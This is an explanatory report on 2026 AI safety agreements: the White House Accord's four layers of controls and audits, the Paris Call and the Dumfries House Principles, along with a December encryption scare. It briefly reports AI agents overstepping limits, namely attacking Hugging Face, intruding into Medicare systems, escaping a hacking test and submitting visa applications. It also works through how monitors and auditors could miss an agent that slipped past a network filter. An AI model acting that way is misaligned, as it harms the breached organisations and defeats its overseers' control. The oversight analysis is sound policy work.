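On 30 November Amodei, one of the Authority's founders, urged Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. The Authority could not do this itself. If Congress granted the power, the Authority could test models and pass its worst findings to an agency able to act on them, much as INPO did with the nuclear regulator.

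## The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies met President Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The first three companies were still planning their Authority. In the Accord, a shorter commitment, all six promise to control their own models and let an outsider check the controls. Over the next ten weeks, some of them also backed the Paris Call, which French president Emmanuel Macron organised in November, and the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched in December.

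Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although both signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

An executive order issued the same day directed the US government to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, as the government had not yet defined the term when the companies signed the accord.

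### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
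2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the system, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The signatories also write that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that Huang had taken this position in September, when he also opposed a coordinated pause. Zuckerberg had also rejected a joint slowdown. None of the four layers limits the pace of development, so the Accord is closer to their view than to Amodei's. But Zuckerberg and Huang accepted outside auditors, which was a real concession because both had publicly opposed federal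 oversight.

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a filter to block nine out of ten requests for help with a chemical weapon, and it does so, the auditor could approve it without asking whether one in ten is too many to let through.

Business Standard points out that the Accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single test method. One company could hire a specialist group for six months, another could hire a general consultancy for a week, and both could claim to have met the third layer. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish an audit, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

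### Following one finding through the layers

Suppose an agent in a training run gets past a network filter and reads files on a hospital's server. OpenAI's agents did similar things in 2026.

The finding can disappear at the first layer if the monitoring software doesn't record the agent's traffic or nobody reads the alert. OpenAI missed several warning signs this way before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

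If the alert reaches the internal team, its members have to decide what it means. They might conclude that an engineer misconfigured the filter, correct the setting and close the case. The company could then say it had fixed the problem, although the agent would be just as willing to get around the next filter. The team's members are also employees, and they would probably need a senior manager's support to stop an expensive training run.

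The auditor could reopen the case only after finding it, and an auditor who reads a random sample of 200 out of 10,000 alerts has a 2 percent chance of seeing any particular one. The company also negotiates the auditor's contract, so it can influence which records the auditor sees.

The board committee might hear of the break-in weeks later, in a summary. It has to make sure the company fixes the problem, but it can either accept the corrected filter or insist on halting the training run. Its members are supposed to be independent, but shareholders elect the directors, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta.

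Even if the finding got through all four layers, none of them would require the company to tell the hospital, the government or the public about it. Under the Accord, OpenAI could still have taken weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

Several layers are much safer than one only if they work independently. Suppose the monitoring, the internal team and the auditor each miss one problem in five:

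chance that all three miss a problem = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

On these numbers, fewer than one problem in a hundred goes undetected, provided that the monitoring, the team and the auditor each search independently. If the team and the auditor read only what the monitoring has flagged, they can't find anything it missed, and at least 20 percent of problems go undetected. An auditor is therefore most useful when it can run its own tests or search the raw records. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching raw records.

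### How much was new

All six signatories had already signed the Seoul commitments, so most of them had promised some version of these controls. In 2023, companies agreed to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The Accord's first layer also covers models that break into systems on their own, and it applies from training onwards. Its wording is broader than that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

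The Accord is weaker in other respects. In Seoul the companies promised to hold back a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. In the Accord they promise to fix problems, which assumes every problem can be fixed. The Seoul promise still stands, but the Accord gives companies no additional reason to keep it.

The quoted list of dangers also omits AI that improves itself without human researchers, which OpenAI's framework tracks and which more than a thousand employees had warned about in July. The phrase "areas like" allows for other dangers, but this is a strange omission from an accord on superintelligence.

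The internal team may be the biggest change for some companies. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers, including all six signatories, and seven scored zero on internal audits. At least one signatory therefore had nothing in writing that resembled the second layer.

The external auditor adds less at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to admitting embedded evaluators. It could add more at the other companies, depending on whom they hire. Responsible Care's experience with outside certification suggests that the audits will matter only if somebody acts on their findings.

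The board committee brings in directors who don't run the company day to day, but the Accord doesn't give them a vote on releases. OpenAI's management makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework, and could continue to do so under the Accord. Anthropic already goes further by requiring both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve some Risk Reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet and set common standards, which overlaps with the role of the planned Authority and may raise antitrust questions. They write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they are committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will in practice stick to self-regulation.

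### The dates agreed in December

The Biden White House created no mechanism to check whether companies kept their 2023 promises. The Trump administration at least set up a task force that met the signatories again. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported on 15 October that the task force had adopted its charter. By then it had taken its first "action", after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

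On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. CNA (2026) reports the White House's wording:

| Layer | What is due | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announcement of a process to implement them | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" (CNA's words) |
| Internal team | Formation of the team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" (CNA's words) |
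| External auditor | Hiring of the auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" (CNA's words) |
| Internal controls | Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" |
| Board committee | A meeting to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

A company that "committed to" having standards by 31 January breaks that commitment if it has none by then, but one that "will aim to" hold a meeting by the same date can miss it and still say that it tried. The softer wording is odd because holding a meeting is the easiest item in the table and depends on nobody outside the company. It is also the only item about reviewing whether the company has complied with the Accord.

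For the firmer promise, CNA quotes the White House as referring to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which doesn't make clear whether all six companies must meet the same minimum. If each writes its own, a company could meet the deadline with a very low standard.

The auditor also has to be in place a month before the standards, which is awkward. That could be an advantage if the auditor helps write the standards, but it would then be assessing its own work. More likely, the early audits will check whatever controls a company already has.

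The deadlines for the auditor and the team are still an improvement on earlier promises because they set a clear test, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. Journalists can ask each company for the auditor's name, but it is harder to find out what the auditor is allowed to see. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also quotes a report that still describes the Accord as "nonbinding".

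### A review framework nobody outside can read

The Accord gives the government no part in checking models, but a separate executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does so through a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release. PPC Land (2026) describes this as a full circle, because Trump had revoked Biden's mandatory rules on sharing test results 17 months earlier. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting government and private computer systems from attack.

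Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with "technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed the order, though with some criticism.

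The review framework that followed over the summer remains unpublished, which makes broad input difficult. Outsiders can't tell which models it covers, what reviewers test, what result would lead reviewers to object, or whether a company has skipped the review. If a developer truthfully announced that the government had reviewed its new model, customers couldn't tell how long the review took.

The government can reasonably withhold its exact questions about biological weapons, since publishing them could help an attacker and let developers train their models to pass. It could still publish the definition of a covered model, the minimum length of a review and a list of the models reviewed. California's law requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks, so in this respect the federal government holds itself to a lower standard than California sets for developers.

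Secret rules are a particular problem when they are also voluntary. If a law sets secret criteria, a court can at least order the government to explain a decision. With a voluntary review, a company can ignore an objection and release the model, and the public may never learn about the objection.

### Asking for confidence

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A moral obligation can influence a company that fears embarrassment, but only if people find out when the company breaks its promise. Publishing the audits would have made the phrase more meaningful.

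In a post quoted by The Western Journal, Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant step that should give people "more confidence" that each laboratory's technology will work as intended. Yeni Şafak also reports that the measures are meant to increase customer and public confidence. This is a legitimate aim, since good controls should make people more confident. But when Zuckerberg posted, the companies had not yet agreed when to hire the auditors, and they took another two months to do so.

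He was also asking people to trust every signatory equally, although their records differ. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C+ and xAI an F. Signing the same text hides such differences, like the smoke screen that King and Lenox described. If the audits were public, people could decide which company deserved more confidence.

### The encryption warnings

At the meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies also tried to calm fears about encryption. According to CNA, they "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

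The fears had grown over several days. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased AI models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call. On the same day the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued the original statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares surged.

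Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, singled out two older kinds of encryption, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, which protect web traffic, private messages and online banking. RSA relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy:

61 × 53 = 3,233

Somebody who knows only 3,233 has to search for its two prime factors. With a number this small the search takes a moment, but real keys use numbers about 600 digits long, and no publicly known method can break them in a useful time on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. People trust RSA mainly because decades of attempts to break it have failed, and an AI that is very good at mathematics could find a way.

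On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies saw no immediate threat and considered the newer, quantum-resistant standards unaffected. The companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

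The official reassurance is therefore based on evidence that the public can't see. The NSA acted on what AI companies had told it in private, and the companies then joined the task force in repeating the government's assessment. The government and the companies were vouching for the same unpublished findings, which is weaker support than two separate investigations would be. The agencies' own cryptographers may well have checked those findings.

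Independent cryptographers did comment on a different discovery, the attack on the newer encryption standards that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November. They considered it impractical and said that it did not affect today's encryption. Their assessment is no reassurance about the weaknesses that the companies confirmed on 5 December, which are in encryption already in use. Caputo and colleagues write that the mixed messages had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the severity of the threat.

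The official wording is also narrower than it sounds, because it excludes only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It does not exclude an immediate threat to a few targets, such as an intelligence service that can read the messages of a few embassies, or a widespread threat that is still some years away.

A threat some years away can still be a reason to hurry, because attackers can record encrypted data now and read it later. Information is at risk if:

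years needed to upgrade + years it must stay secret > years until an attack becomes practical

If a hospital needs five years to upgrade and its records must stay private for another 20, a practical attack that arrives in 12 years would expose records copied before the upgrade. The NSA could therefore tell everybody to hurry and also say there was no immediate threat, without contradicting itself.

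The reassurance is more believable because officials also urged people that day to hurry and replace their encryption, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to calm people. An anonymous US official's argument that "bank accounts are not being drained" is less convincing, since a spy who could break encryption would try not to be noticed.

Companies have a good reason to keep the details private, because publishing a working method would give it to criminals before banks could upgrade. The companies could show the method in confidence to cryptographers who work for neither them nor the government, and who could publish their opinion of the danger without describing the method.

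The companies' conduct here compares well with OpenAI's handling of the Medicare intrusion. They warned the government about a danger before anyone was known to have exploited it, and the warning led to practical advice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked this cooperation to the Accord, saying companies must act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". But none of the four layers requires a company to report a dangerous discovery to the government. The closest earlier promise is the 2023 commitment to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities.

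### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video, to discuss the security risks of AI. The meeting ended with the Paris Call. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six governments among the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including SaferAI, which had graded the companies' safety frameworks.

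Several participants are missing from the list. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which may explain Japan's absence. The Call remains open to new signatories.

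The Call is unusual in that governments, companies and campaigners signed the same text but took on different duties. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response to the most advanced models. That description is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies from several continents had made two and a half years earlier.

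They promised a common framework for testing models for loss of control and for malicious use, including cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would make companies' results easier to compare, which the Accord does nothing to ensure. How much is published will depend on who decides what is sensitive, because a company might want to classify an embarrassing result that way.

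The signatories also promised better early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including loss of control. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had no such agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, have now made this promise. The signatories have yet to decide whether to create a dedicated body for this work.

Developers of advanced models also agreed to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, set up mechanisms to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Shutdown mechanisms can fail, as OpenAI's automated kill switch did in September, but the reported promise doesn't include regular tests of them or any description of when a company must use them.

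The governments plan confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report large-scale risks without fear of retaliation. These could be valuable at companies that restrict what outside evaluators may publish from conversations with staff. The governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The Accord's four layers don't cover liability, and neither do most of the earlier promises, although a company that expects to pay for damage has a strong reason to prevent it.

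Libnanews notes that the French announcement contains neither a timetable nor sanctions. Mistral still has no public safety framework despite its promise in Seoul, so it is an early test of whether signing the Call changes what companies do. The Call will have achieved something that Seoul didn't if Mistral now publishes a full account of its models' risks.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles first gathered AI executives in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. After further confidential discussions organised by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, he launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch. Huang, who had attended the September meeting, was absent.

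Reports differ on what the companies did. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that leading firms, including Nvidia, agreed on the principles. The National reports that the executives forged them. Freedom Bunker, citing the BBC and the Press Association, reports that the companies helped draft the principles but that none formally signed them. Royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception.

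These accounts are compatible if "agreed" means only informal support. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which closely follows the foundation's announcement, describes the principles as a framework and mentions no signatures. The safest conclusion is that the companies endorsed the principles without signing them. A company that never signed could later say that it helped with a discussion but promised nothing. Because the discussions were confidential, outsiders can't tell which principles a company supported and which it merely tolerated.

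Most of the principles are general. According to LBC, they call for AI that is useful to humans and good for nature, with honesty and safety built in from the start, and for a fair division of its benefits and burdens. Some more specific principles say that decisions to kill, convict, or deny somebody care or liberty must remain with humans, that human approval can't be a formality, and that red lines on biological weapons, self-copying AI, and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. They also state that "technical power confers no right to govern".

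A hospital could apply the rule about human decisions immediately. If software recommends refusing patients treatment and a doctor approves 300 such recommendations in an hour, the doctor has 12 seconds for each, and the approval is a formality. The red lines are harder to apply because they depend on an agreement that governments haven't made. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could copy itself as a reason to impose stricter safeguards, without waiting for governments.

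The National quotes another principle, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Its effect depends on who decides what was foreseeable. After the Hugging Face attack, a developer could hardly call an agent's escape from a hacking test unforeseeable.

According to IT-Online, the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and Freedom Bunker notes that they have no enforcement and no reporting requirement. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, responded that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, this is a stronger commitment than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the framework includes a clause on careless competitors.

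| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Companies | Six signed | Ten signed | Several helped draft them, and none formally signed |
| Governments | The US president signed | Six signed | None signed, though the British prime minister attended |
| Outside checks | An auditor for each company | Evaluation by qualified independent experts | No procedure |
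| Publication | Not required by the four layers | Non-sensitive test results in a public repository | No reporting requirement |
| Shutdown | Not among the four layers | Developers set up ways to stop their models | No procedure, but red lines should require international agreement |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced | None |
| Penalty | None | None announced | None |

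The Accord makes the narrowest promises of the three, but it is the only one that sets dates. The Paris Call is broader, and a company that kept all its commitments would reveal much more about its models. Of the Accord's six signatories, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call; Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not. If their auditors' findings count as test results, Anthropic and OpenAI should publish at least the non-sensitive ones under the Paris Call, although the Accord alone would let them keep every finding private.

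Britain hopes to turn such promises into firmer commitments during its G20 presidency. Freedom Bunker reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. They would have to settle questions that the three texts leave open, including who tests the models, who sees the results and what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate.
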